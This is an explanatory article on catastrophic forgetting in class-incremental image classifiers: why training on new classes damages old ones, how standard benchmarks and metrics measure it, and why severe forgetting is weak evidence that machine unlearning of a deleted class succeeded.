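# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning, and how it confuses the evaluation of unlearning

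## What do forgetting and unlearning mean for a classifier that keeps gaining classes?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on new material sharply reduces its performance on earlier material. Machine unlearning means deliberately removing, on request, what a model learned from particular training data. Both can make a model fail on the same images, so they are easy to confuse when a model keeps gaining classes and is also subject to deletion requests.

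Suppose a company trains an image classifier to recognise ten employees from photographs at the front door, with one class per person. Months later, ten more people join, and the company trains the same network further on photographs of only the newcomers. The network now names the newcomers reliably but does badly on the original ten. It correctly names the person in class 7, one of the original ten, in 4% of photographs, slightly below the 5% expected from guessing at random among twenty names. That person then leaves and asks the company to delete their photographs and whatever the model learned from them. An engineer runs a deletion procedure, and accuracy on class 7 falls from 4% to 0%.

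Those two numbers are very weak evidence of whether the procedure worked. Accuracy was already near its minimum before the unlearning request, and it could have fallen that far in several ways, some of which leave most of the network unchanged.

### From pixels to a name

All layers of the network except the last turn the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, the features, perhaps a few hundred of them. Nobody assigns meanings to the features; training settles what they respond to. The last layer turns them into one score per class, the logit. If $h(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, the logit for class $o$ is

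$$z_o = w_o \cdot h(x) + b_o$$

where the weights $w_o$ and the single number $b_o$ belong to class $o$ alone, while all classes share the features. A function known as softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(o \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Because the softmax denominator sums over every class, raising one class's logit lowers the probability of all the others. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth class with a logit of 4 lowers the first class's probability from 0.67 to 0.11, even though its logit is still 2.

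Training starts from random weights and a set of labelled images. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. The training program takes a small batch of images, works out how the average loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. The loss depends only on the images in the batch, so when the batches contain only newcomers, it doesn't measure whether the network still recognises the first ten employees. Steps that improve recognition of the newcomers can then undo what earlier steps achieved.

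### Three questions about the same image

How severe the forgetting looks depends on what the tester asks the network. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with Split MNIST, which divides a collection of handwritten digits into five stages of two digits each. The paper shuffles the digits, but numerical order is easier to follow, with 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, and so on. After the last stage, the tester shows the network an image of a 2.

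In task-incremental learning the tester adds that the image comes from the second stage, so the network only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning the tester gives no such hint, but every stage has the same possible answers, such as "even" and "odd", so the network doesn't need to work out which stage the image came from. In class-incremental learning the tester gives no hint either, and the network has to choose among all ten digits. Formally, with $\mathcal{X}$ for the images, $\mathcal{C}$ for the stages and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the labels within a stage, the network has to learn a mapping $\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$ in the first setting, $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ in the second and $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$ in the third.

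The table gives the final accuracy that van de Ven and colleagues measured for a network with no protection against forgetting, and for the same network trained on all stages at once. Split CIFAR-100 consists of small colour photographs in a hundred classes, introduced ten classes at a time.

| Setting | Question about an image of a 2 | Split MNIST: in stages / all at once | Split CIFAR-100: in stages / all at once |
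|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | It is a 2 or a 3. Which? | 84% / 100% | 61% / 79% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it even or odd? | 60% / 99% | 18% / 47% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 20% / 98% | 8% / 50% |

A class-incremental score of 20% on the digits is what a network would get by classifying the last two digits correctly and never predicting the other eight. On the same pairs of digits, the task-incremental score is 84%. The gap comes partly from the different question at test time and partly from a difference in training. In the task-incremental runs, the softmax covered only the current stage's classes during training, so new classes never competed with old ones, whereas in the class-incremental runs it always covered all classes.

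The front-door classifier is class-incremental because no one tells it whether a visitor belongs to the old group or the new one. It must tell person 3 from person 14 without having had photographs of both in the same stage. Van de Ven and colleagues identify this as the particular difficulty of the setting. For example, a model that learns cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must also tell a cat from a cow.

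### Thirty-odd years of the same problem

According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, so forgetting would be mild. McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 by training a small network on seventeen additions involving a one until it solved them all, then on seventeen additions involving a two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. Adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing weights did not fix the problem. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less under comparable conditions.

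Ratcliff found the same collapse in 1990 in network models of recognition memory. The models also became worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more. By 1999, when French reviewed the field, researchers had tried reducing the overlap between a network's internal patterns for different items and rehearsing old items alongside new ones.

Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both sets of material if training mixes them, so forgetting doesn't happen because the network is too small. Measures that protect old learning tend to impair new learning, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma, which Grossberg described in 1982. If the company freezes every weight after the first stage, the door classifier still recognizes its first ten people but can't learn an eleventh. The company could instead store all the photographs and retrain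 from scratch each time someone joins. Van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry often retrain periodically, although this requires a lot of computation. The company would also have to keep everyone's old photographs, and some people may want to withdraw theirs.

### Why anyone asks for deletion

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan et al., 2019) begins with an email that one of its authors received from the UK Biobank, a research collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and the researchers were to stop using their data. Researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on that collection, and deleting rows from a database does not change the classifiers already trained on them.

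Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, but organisations may refuse under five exceptions. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national data protection authorities, reports in *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that this is among the data rights people exercise most often.

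It is less settled whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce it. If a developer processed data unlawfully, authorities may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete any facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photographs. Unlearning could be a less drastic remedy than deleting the model, provided that someone can show it worked.

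Other requests concern content that nobody should have used for training. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed the 2,832 categories of people in ImageNet, a widely used image dataset. They judged 1,593 of the labels offensive or otherwise unsafe and planned to remove them all, along with the 600,040 images attached. That removal covers whole classes, but the images to delete can also be scattered through a dataset, as in NudeNet, which contains more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. 404 Media reported in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* that analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had identified over 120 pictures of known abuse victims in NudeNet, after more than 250 academic works had cited or used it. Removing images from a dataset does not change the models already trained on it.

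### What exact unlearning requires

Ginart and colleagues wanted a model to be, after deletion, as if the deleted record had never been there. The formal version compares two procedures. Let $A$ be a training procedure, $D$ the training data and $D_f$ the part to delete. An unlearning procedure $U$ takes the trained model and the request and returns a new model. It achieves exact unlearning if

$$U(D, D_f, A(D)) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f)$$

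where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still uses the definition in this form.

The definition uses distributions because training is random. The initial weights and the order of the batches differ from run to run, so two runs on identical data produce different models. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Unlearning*, comparing weights therefore can't prove whether two models had the same training data. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model can't show whether the unlearning meets the definition.

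Retraining from scratch without $D_f$ satisfies the definition trivially. For neural networks, *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, describes retraining all or part of the model as the only known route to exactness. Cheaper methods aim at an approximate version, in which for every set $R$ of possible models

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus D_f) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[U(D, D_f, A(D)) \in R] + \delta$$

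and the same holds with the two procedures swapped. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer could hardly tell which procedure had produced a given model; zero for both is exact unlearning. Neither version guarantees a good model. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, point out that a training procedure which returns the same constant model whatever the data would pass perfectly. A useful method also has to preserve accuracy on the retained classes, the ones nobody asked to remove.

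When training happens in stages, $A$ must stand for the entire sequence. For the door classifier, the right-hand side of the definition describes models the company could have obtained by training on the nine other original employees and then on the ten newcomers, with the same settings throughout. Such a model is a never-trained reference for class 7, the forget class.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two goals: removing the effect of specific examples, which the paper calls untraining, and removing an entire concept of which those examples are only a sample. Deleting a whole class avoids this ambiguity, because the two goals coincide if the request covers every training image of the concept.

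### Lost performance and absent influence

To measure forgetting, one compares a model with its own past: class 7 scored well after the first stage and 4% after the second. Influence needs a different comparison, between models that had the data and models that did not. Feldman's memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues use to explain the idea, does this for a single example $x$ with label $y$:

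$$\Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x) = y] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x\})}[f(x) = y]$$

Their example is a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". Models trained on it may learn to predict "chair", but models trained without it almost certainly won't, so the score is high.

A training example can also affect how the network classifies other examples. Photographs of class 7 may have shaped features that the network now uses to tell person 12 from person 15. This influence is hard to undo because, as Bourtoule and colleagues stress, each update builds on all the updates before it. The company's second round of training started from weights that training on class 7 had already shaped.

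A model's accuracy on training examples therefore doesn't show whether they still influence it. If the departing employee had asked for the deletion of only three photographs out of fifty, a model retrained without those three would probably still name the person correctly in them, and so should a properly unlearned one. Conversely, the engineer could have reduced accuracy on class 7 to 0% by making $b_7$ a large negative number. This changes one number in the last layer and leaves every feature as it was, so the class's training data would still influence the model.

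Liu and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary forgetting, even when severe, may not satisfy a deletion request. It happens gradually, while the person who made the request may want deletion at once, and it doesn't guarantee that someone inspecting the model can't recover the information or detect that the training took place. They add that pushing performance as low as possible can itself reveal the training, if a model without it would have done better.

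Forgetting is a loss of performance, and the 4% on class 7 is evidence of such a loss. Unlearning means that the deleted data no longer has any influence on the model, and neither the 4% nor the 0% is enough by itself to establish that.

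## Why does training on new classes damage the old ones?

The door classifier lost its ability to recognise class 7 while training on photographs of ten other people. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) name several causes of such forgetting: the output layer becomes biased towards recent classes, the weights drift and change the features, and the network confuses classes that never appeared in the same training stage. We can derive the bias with a short calculation.

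### What one training step does to the scores

Writing out the softmax in the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$ gives

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of some class $o$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $o$ is the correct label and nothing otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_o} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just the probability of class $o$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_o} = p(o \mid x) - \mathbb{1}[o = y]$$

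where $\mathbb{1}[o = y]$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other class. Training moves each logit against its gradient. Suppose the network gives a newcomer's photograph a probability of 0.5 for the right name, 0.3 for class 7 and 0.2 for someone else. The gradients are then −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the right name's logit rises and the other two fall.

In the second round of training, class 7 is never the correct label, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is positive on every photograph, and every step pushes that logit down. In *SS-IL*, Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020) argue that these downward pushes are the root cause of the bias towards new classes. If the company trained on all twenty people at once, photographs of class 7 would keep pushing its logit back up.

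This concerns the scores on new photographs. The scores on old ones change too, because the same weights produce both. The gradient for the weights $w_o$ is the logit's gradient multiplied by the features. One step of learning rate $\eta$ (the length of the step) on a new photograph $x'$ therefore changes the old class's logit on an old photograph $x$ by

$$\Delta z_o(x) = -\eta \, p(o \mid x') \, \big( h(x') \cdot h(x) + 1 \big)$$

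if the features stay fixed. The 1 comes from $b_o$, which falls for all images alike. The dot product measures how much the two photographs' features overlap. In many networks the last operation before the output layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so the overlap can't be negative, and the old logit falls on old photographs as well.

### An example with three features

Suppose a network has two classes, three frozen features and no $b$ terms. An old image has features $(1,1,0)$ and a new image has $(1,0,1)$. The old class starts with weights $(0,3,0)$ and the new class with $(0,0,0)$, so the old image scores 3 for the old class and 0 for the new one.

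Each training step on the new image subtracts a multiple of $(1,0,1)$ from the old class's weights and adds the same multiple to the new class's weights. If these multiples add up to $a$ over many steps, the old class's weights become $(-a, 3, -a)$ and the new class's become $(a, 0, a)$. The old image then scores $3 - a$ for its own class and $a$ for the new one, so the network misclassifies it once $a$ exceeds 1.5. The step counts below are for a learning rate of 0.1.

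| $a$ | Old image: old / new score | New image: old / new score | Probability of the right class for the new image | Steps, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 / 0.5 | −1 / 1 | 88% | 20 |
| 1 | 2 / 1 | −2 / 2 | 98.2% | 140 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 | −3 / 3 | 99.8% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | −4 / 4 | 99.97% | 7,500 |

The old image's features are $(1,1,0)$ in every row. Its second feature still distinguishes it from the new image, and the old class's weight of 3 on that feature never changes. All the damage comes through the first feature, which the two images share.

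The table also shows that the push weakens during training, because the gradient for the old class equals the probability the network gives that class, which shrinks. Here the network gives the new image's correct class a probability of 98% long before it misclassifies the old image. With more overlap, forgetting happens sooner. If the shared feature had the value 2 in both images, the old image's scores would be $3 - 4a$ and $4a$, and the network would misclassify it in fewer than fifty steps.

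### Bias towards recent classes

One response is to freeze the old classes' output weights. In the example, the old image would then keep its score of 3, but the new class's score on it would still rise to $a$, so freezing only raises the value of $a$ at which the two scores are equal from 1.5 to 3.

Masana and colleagues tried the same thing on CIFAR-100, split into ten stages of ten classes. When they froze every layer but the last after the first stage, final accuracy over all hundred classes was 5.3% if training could change the old classes' output weights and 14.4% if it could not. When all layers could change, the figures were 7.9% and 10.1%. Protecting a class's output weights helps less when the features they multiply are changing, which would explain the smaller gain. Even 14.4% is poor, because the new classes' scores on old images still rise, and features learned from ten classes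 may not suit the other ninety.

Replay mixes a small stored sample of old images into the new training data. These images push the old logits up, but usually far too rarely. Ahn and colleagues trained on ImageNet in ten stages of a hundred classes, with room for 10,000 stored images. By the last stage, this left 11 images for each old class, against well over a thousand for each new one. The network's predictions for images from earlier stages were heavily biased towards the last stage's classes, even though the loss included a term that kept its outputs close to those of its previous version. *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (2022) reports that, even with replay, logits were on average much higher for the classes just learned.

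In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the damage lies in the last layer. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five stages of twenty classes, with 2,000 stored images, and final accuracy was 40.34%. They then froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on the full training data for all hundred classes. Accuracy rose to 60.93% with the same features.

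That experiment slightly overstates the bias, because the layer was retrained using old images that the original network no longer had. But Wu and colleagues also reached 56.69% by using just two adjustable numbers to rescale and shift the new classes' logits. So about 16 of the 21 points came from scores that were systematically too high for new classes. A network trained on everything at once did better than 60.93%, and Wu and colleagues attributed that remaining gap to the features.

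More recent work confirms the main finding but adds a second cause. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) used three image datasets and two families of network, and compared each network's accuracy on old classes with that of a new output layer fitted to the same features. The gap was large when all classes shared one output layer, and it closed only when the network replayed nearly all of the old data. One reason is the imbalance between old and new classes. Another is that many different boundaries classify the few stored images perfectly, and most of those boundaries are wrong for the rest of the class. Sampling old and new classes equally often would not solve this second problem.

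### Drift of the features

The features in the example stayed fixed, but ordinary training changes every layer, so it can also change the features. If the old image's features drifted from $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,0.3,0)$, its score for the old class would fall from 3 to 0.9, even with that class's weights unchanged at $(0,3,0)$.

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) studied forgetting without the bias of the output layer by splitting the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two stages of five and giving each stage its own output layer. Training on the second stage did not change the first output layer, so any loss of accuracy on the first five classes had to come from changes in the features. They tested three common designs of image network. Accuracy on the first five classes, where guessing would give 20%, fell from 87% to 48% in a DenseNet, from 77% to 59% in a ResNet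 and from 80% to 59% in a VGG.

To find out which layers were responsible, Ramasesh and colleagues compared each layer's output on the same images before and after the second stage, using a similarity score between 0 and 1 that ignores rotations and uniform rescaling. Layers near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a lot. Freezing the lowest layers during the second stage barely reduced accuracy on the new classes. They then reset blocks of layers in the fully trained network to their values from the end of the first stage. Resetting the highest layers recovered much of the lost accuracy, far more than resetting the same number of the lowest layers.

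I think the resetting experiment is the most convincing of these because it acts directly on the lost accuracy. The freezing experiment shows only that the network could learn the new classes without changing the lower layers.

 

The pattern also held in a variant with a single output layer, where the labels stayed the same but the images changed, for instance from dolphins to whales under the label "aquatic mammals".

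In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) tested whether a network's features still carry information about classes it has forgotten. They trained a ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks, on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. After the last stage, its accuracy on the first ten classes was zero. They then fitted a linear probe, a new linear classifier on frozen features, to each block. Probes on the first three blocks scored 100% to 104% of what they had scored right after the first stage, and a probe on the fourth scored 76%. The study is small, covers a single group of classes, and gives two different starting accuracies for that group (54.8% and 63.0%), so the exact figures deserve little weight. The survival of the early features is also limited evidence that the network retained what it had learned about these classes. Even before any forgetting, a probe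 on the first block did slightly better than one on the fourth, which suggests that early features are useful for telling many kinds of images apart and owe little to these ten classes in particular.

Drift can also show up in a single feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a last-layer feature that responds to flat surfaces such as floors. This feature was important in the first stage but had faded by the fifth. By then, a middle-layer feature that apparently responds to the same thing was important.

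To describe where the drifting features go, Lanzillotta and colleagues take the average features of each class in the current training data, subtract the overall average, and consider the space that the resulting vectors span. Without replay, the averages of old classes lose almost their entire component in this space soon after a new stage begins. By this measure, an old class then looks just like a class from a future stage that the network has never trained on, which makes it hard to tell whether a class was forgotten or never learned.

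Something does remain in the other directions. Once the network fits its current data closely, training steps hardly touch that remainder, but weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, wears it away. In the derivation by Lanzillotta and colleagues, the old class's average shrinks over $t$ steps by a factor of

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 61% would be left after 100,000 steps. Networks that started from pretrained weights behaved differently in their experiments: their features for old classes stayed almost as separable as before, even with very little replay.

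In *Layers Matter*, Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) recommend protecting early layers strongly and letting deeper layers change. They write forgetting as a sum over layers, in which each layer's contribution depends on how sharply the loss curves in that layer's steepest direction. A small change in a sharply curved layer can therefore do more harm than a large change in a flat one. Two existing methods forgot less when they followed this advice. This is compatible with what Ramasesh and colleagues found, because early layers may change little in ordinary training and still cause the most forgetting when disturbed.

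Some drift partly reverses for a time. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on only the new biographies, and then slowly declined without recovering again.

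Their explanation starts from the same overlap as the three-feature example. Because all the facts share some structure, each training step on a new fact moves the internal representations of all old facts in roughly the same direction. The model then favours the new answers over the old ones, but the representations of the old facts keep their positions relative to each other. Once the model has learned the new facts, this shared shift starts to interfere with them, because a normalisation layer fixes the overall size of each representation, so a large shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. Further training then undoes the shift, but smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

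Whether image classifiers recover in this way is an open question. Class-incremental training meets one of the conditions, because all the labels in a new stage belong to new classes, so the training steps push the model in a shared direction.

### Confusion between classes never trained together

Even if the output layer were corrected and all drift stopped, the network would still have difficulty telling person 3 from person 14, because the two never appeared in the same stage. Suppose person 3 is the only one of the original ten who wears glasses. A feature that responds to glasses is enough to identify person 3, so the first round of training may produce little else that is specific to that face. Person 14 is the only newcomer with glasses, so the same feature is enough in the second round. At the door, the two people may have nearly identical features. Masana and colleagues stress that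 this confusion affects all layers of the network, not only the last.

Task-incremental learning avoids both this confusion and the bias of the output layer. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, measured their combined effect by training the same kind of network with a shared output layer and with separate ones, without any protection against forgetting. On Split MNIST, final accuracy was 19.7% with the shared layer and 92.2% with separate layers. On CIFAR-10 in five stages, it was 17.5% with the shared layer and 79.2% with separate layers. Even with separate layers, drift lowered accuracy on a pair of classes by an average of 9 percentage points on Split MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10.

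In another experiment, Hidekel and Raviv trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with one output layer for all ten. They used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier training. The network classified 84.4% of the old digits correctly when its outputs were restricted to 0 to 4, but labelled 98.7% of them as new digits when all ten outputs were available. Without EWC, the figures were 29.8% and 100%.

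Hidekel and Raviv call this confusion between tasks, but a bias towards new classes would produce the same numbers. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether adding a constant to the old classes' logits corrects the errors. In the three-feature example with $a = 2$, the old image scores 1 for its own class and 2 for the new one, and the new image scores −4 for the old class and 4 for its own. Adding 3 to the old class's logit changes these scores to 4 against 2 and −1 against 4, so both images are classified correctly and the error was purely bias. No constant works for persons 3 and 14, because any shift that corrects the result for one makes the other wrong.

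Confusion in this narrower sense is hard to isolate by experiment. Wu and colleagues found a gap between a network with a retrained last layer and one trained on everything at once, but both confusion and drift contribute to that gap.

### Which old classes suffer most

New classes should do the most damage when they resemble the old ones only partly. Ramasesh and colleagues analysed a network with frozen features, like the one in the example, and showed that the old scores cannot change if the old and new features have no overlap. If the new data are identical to the old data, the second stage just continues the first stage's training, so it does no damage either.

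Ramasesh and colleagues ran experiments whose results at first seemed contradictory. Networks that had learned to tell two animals apart forgot less when the second stage also consisted of two animals than when it consisted of two objects, such as a plane and a car. But when the first stage contained deer, dogs, ships and trucks, a second stage with cats and horses mostly reduced accuracy on the animals. They explain that a network trained only on animals has not developed separate features for objects, so its representations of objects overlap with those of animals, while a network trained on both keeps them apart. When they blended the images and labels of the two stages in varying proportions, forgetting peaked at an intermediate blend.

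Hidekel and Raviv give an exact formula for the frozen case, provided that training minimises squared error instead of the usual loss. With one old image, one new image and no penalty on changing the weights, it reduces to

$$\Delta f(x) = -\frac{h(x) \cdot h(x')}{h(x') \cdot h(x')} \, r$$

where $f$ is the score for one class and $r$ is the error in that score on the new image before training. In the three-feature example the overlap is 1 and the new image's overlap with itself is 2. If the target for the new class is 1, its error starts at −1, so its score on the old image rises by 0.5. The old class's score on the new image is already 0, as it should be, so nothing changes there. The old image ends with 3 against 0.5 and the network still classifies it correctly. Squared error stops pushing when the score reaches its target, while the usual loss goes on rewarding a wider margin.

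For frozen features, the formula follows from algebra, so its near-perfect fit in Hidekel and Raviv's tests is no surprise. The tests also show that the damage is concentrated. On Split MNIST, a single pattern of change across the old images' scores accounted for 78% of it on average. When they replaced the real errors on the new digits with random ones of the same size, the change spread over more than a hundred patterns. The total overlap between two stages also predicted how much forgetting would follow, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on the digits but only 0.36 on CIFAR-10, where all layers could change and the frozen-feature account fits less well.

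With replay, the similarity between old and new classes before training predicts forgetting even less well. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, sampled 1,200 training stages on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, always storing the same number of images for every old class. They measured forgetting as the share of its original accuracy that a class had lost. The most and least forgotten classes in a stage differed by about 0.6 on average on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, roughly the gap between a class that lost three quarters of its accuracy and one that lost a tenth. Earlier work had proposed predicting which classes would be forgotten most from how strongly the network mistakes new images for each old class before the stage begins. By the third stage on Tiny-ImageNet, that measure had a rank correlation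 of only 0.25 with actual forgetting.

Tamajo and colleagues did better by tracking the last layer's gradients during training. For each old class, they added up how far the new images pushed its output weights in the wrong direction, as described at the start of this section. This total correlated with forgetting at 0.65 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. The mismatch between the gradient from a class's few stored images and the gradient from its full training set was a stronger predictor, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny-ImageNet. Controlled experiments suggested that the push from new classes partly causes this mismatch. The team measured only the last layer because tracking every layer would have needed too many computing resources, and these correlations don't prove that either the push or the mismatch causes forgetting.

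The door classifier could therefore have the same number of stored photographs for two of the original ten employees and still recognize them with very different accuracies after the newcomers arrive, even though nobody asked for either employee to be deleted.

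## What do the standard incremental benchmarks measure?

To build a benchmark for incremental learning, researchers divide the classes of an existing dataset into groups. They train a network on one group after another and test it on held-out images after each stage. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) proposed the procedure that most class-incremental studies still follow, in which the classes arrive in a fixed random order and each test covers all the classes so far.

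| Benchmark | Content | Training / test images | Common split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 10 handwritten digits | 60,000 / 10,000 | 5 stages of 2 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 / 10,000 | 5 stages of 2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 100 classes, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 / 10,000 | 5, 10 or 20 equal stages |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64×64 pixels | 100,000 / varies | 10 stages of 20 |
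| ImageNet-100 | 100 ImageNet classes | about 130,000 / 5,000 | 10 stages of 10 |
| ImageNet-1000 | 1,000 classes | 1.28 million / 50,000 | 10 stages of 100 |
| CUB | 200 bird species | about 30 per species for training | 10 stages of 20 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 classes as drawings, sculptures and the like | 24,000 / 6,000 | 10 stages of 20 |
| ImageNet-A | 200 classes, photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong | about 6,000 / 1,500 | 10 stages of 20 |

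Researchers mostly use the last three to test networks that start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Tiny-ImageNet has no fixed test set because its official test labels are unavailable, as *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) notes, so researchers set aside their own test images.

### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, objected that most studies reported only an average over everything learned. They proposed recording a matrix in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on the test images of stage $j$ after training on stage $i$. Here is an invented example with three stages of equal size:

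| | Stage 1 classes | Stage 2 classes | Stage 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 90% | | |
| After stage 2 | 50% | 88% | |
| After stage 3 | 20% | 60% | 86% |

Each row has an average,

$$A_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} R_{i,j}$$

which gives 90%, 69% and 55.3%. The last of these is the final average accuracy. The mean of all three, 71.4%, is the average incremental accuracy, which Rebuffi and colleagues suggested for anyone who wants a single number.

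To measure the loss itself, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare each old stage's final accuracy with its best earlier accuracy. With $T$ stages in all, the forgetting measure is

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j \le i < T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\Big)$$

In the example, stage 1 has lost 70 points and stage 2 has lost 28, so $F$ is 49. Backward transfer, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, instead compares the final accuracy with the accuracy right after the stage in question:

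$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\big)$$

Backward transfer here is −49, the negative of the forgetting score, because both old stages scored highest just after the network learned them. The two measures differ in size if accuracy rises before it falls. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a stage that scores 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% in successive tests. Its forgetting is 30 points, measured from the 80% peak, and its backward transfer is −20, measured from the initial 70%.

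Average incremental accuracy can make severe forgetting look mild, because it includes the early tests, when there was little to forget. Suppose a network learns classes in ten equal stages and, after each stage, scores 90% on the newest classes and zero on all earlier ones. Its final accuracy is 9%, but its average incremental accuracy is 26.4%. *Class-Incremental Learning: A Survey* (2023) reports similar figures, 9.09% and 26.25%, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 in ten stages without protection against forgetting.

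Papers also use the same metric name for different calculations. "Average accuracy" means the final 55.3% in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's paper and the 71.4% in the *Survey*. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) averages all six entries of such a matrix, which would give 65.7%. Its "backward transfer" is the average of the entries below the diagonal, here +43.3, while *FreeMOCA* (2026) averages the losses after every stage, which would give −46. On ImageNet, Rebuffi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes, so those figures aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy.

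### How the set-up changes the score

The number of stages largely determines the final accuracy of an unprotected network. The *Survey* reports 9.09% on CIFAR-100 with ten stages and 4.83% with twenty. Rebuffi and colleagues found that such a network predicts only classes from the latest stage, so it can't score above 10% with ten stages or 5% with twenty. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the network forgot more per class.

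Another common split puts half of the classes in the first stage and divides the rest equally among later stages. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) uses "Base-50, Inc-10" to mean fifty classes first and then ten at a time. This split favours methods that protect what the network has already learned and methods that freeze its features after the first stage, because starting with fifty classes gives the network more varied features.

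The reported accuracy also depends on how the average weights the large first stage. If the first fifty classes end at 40% accuracy and the other fifty at 80%, accuracy over all test images is 60%. Averaging over the six stages, as in the formula for $A_i$, gives 73.3%, because the first stage counts for only a sixth of the average.

Class order has a large effect on accuracy in small experiments. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used six classes in three stages, few enough to run all 90 possible orders. For one method on CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy differed by up to 20% between the easiest and hardest orders. Orders tended to be hard when similar classes, such as apples and pears, shared a stage. Studies usually report the mean and spread over three to five random orders. In these experiments, so few orders could give an inaccurate mean and made the spread look much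 too small.

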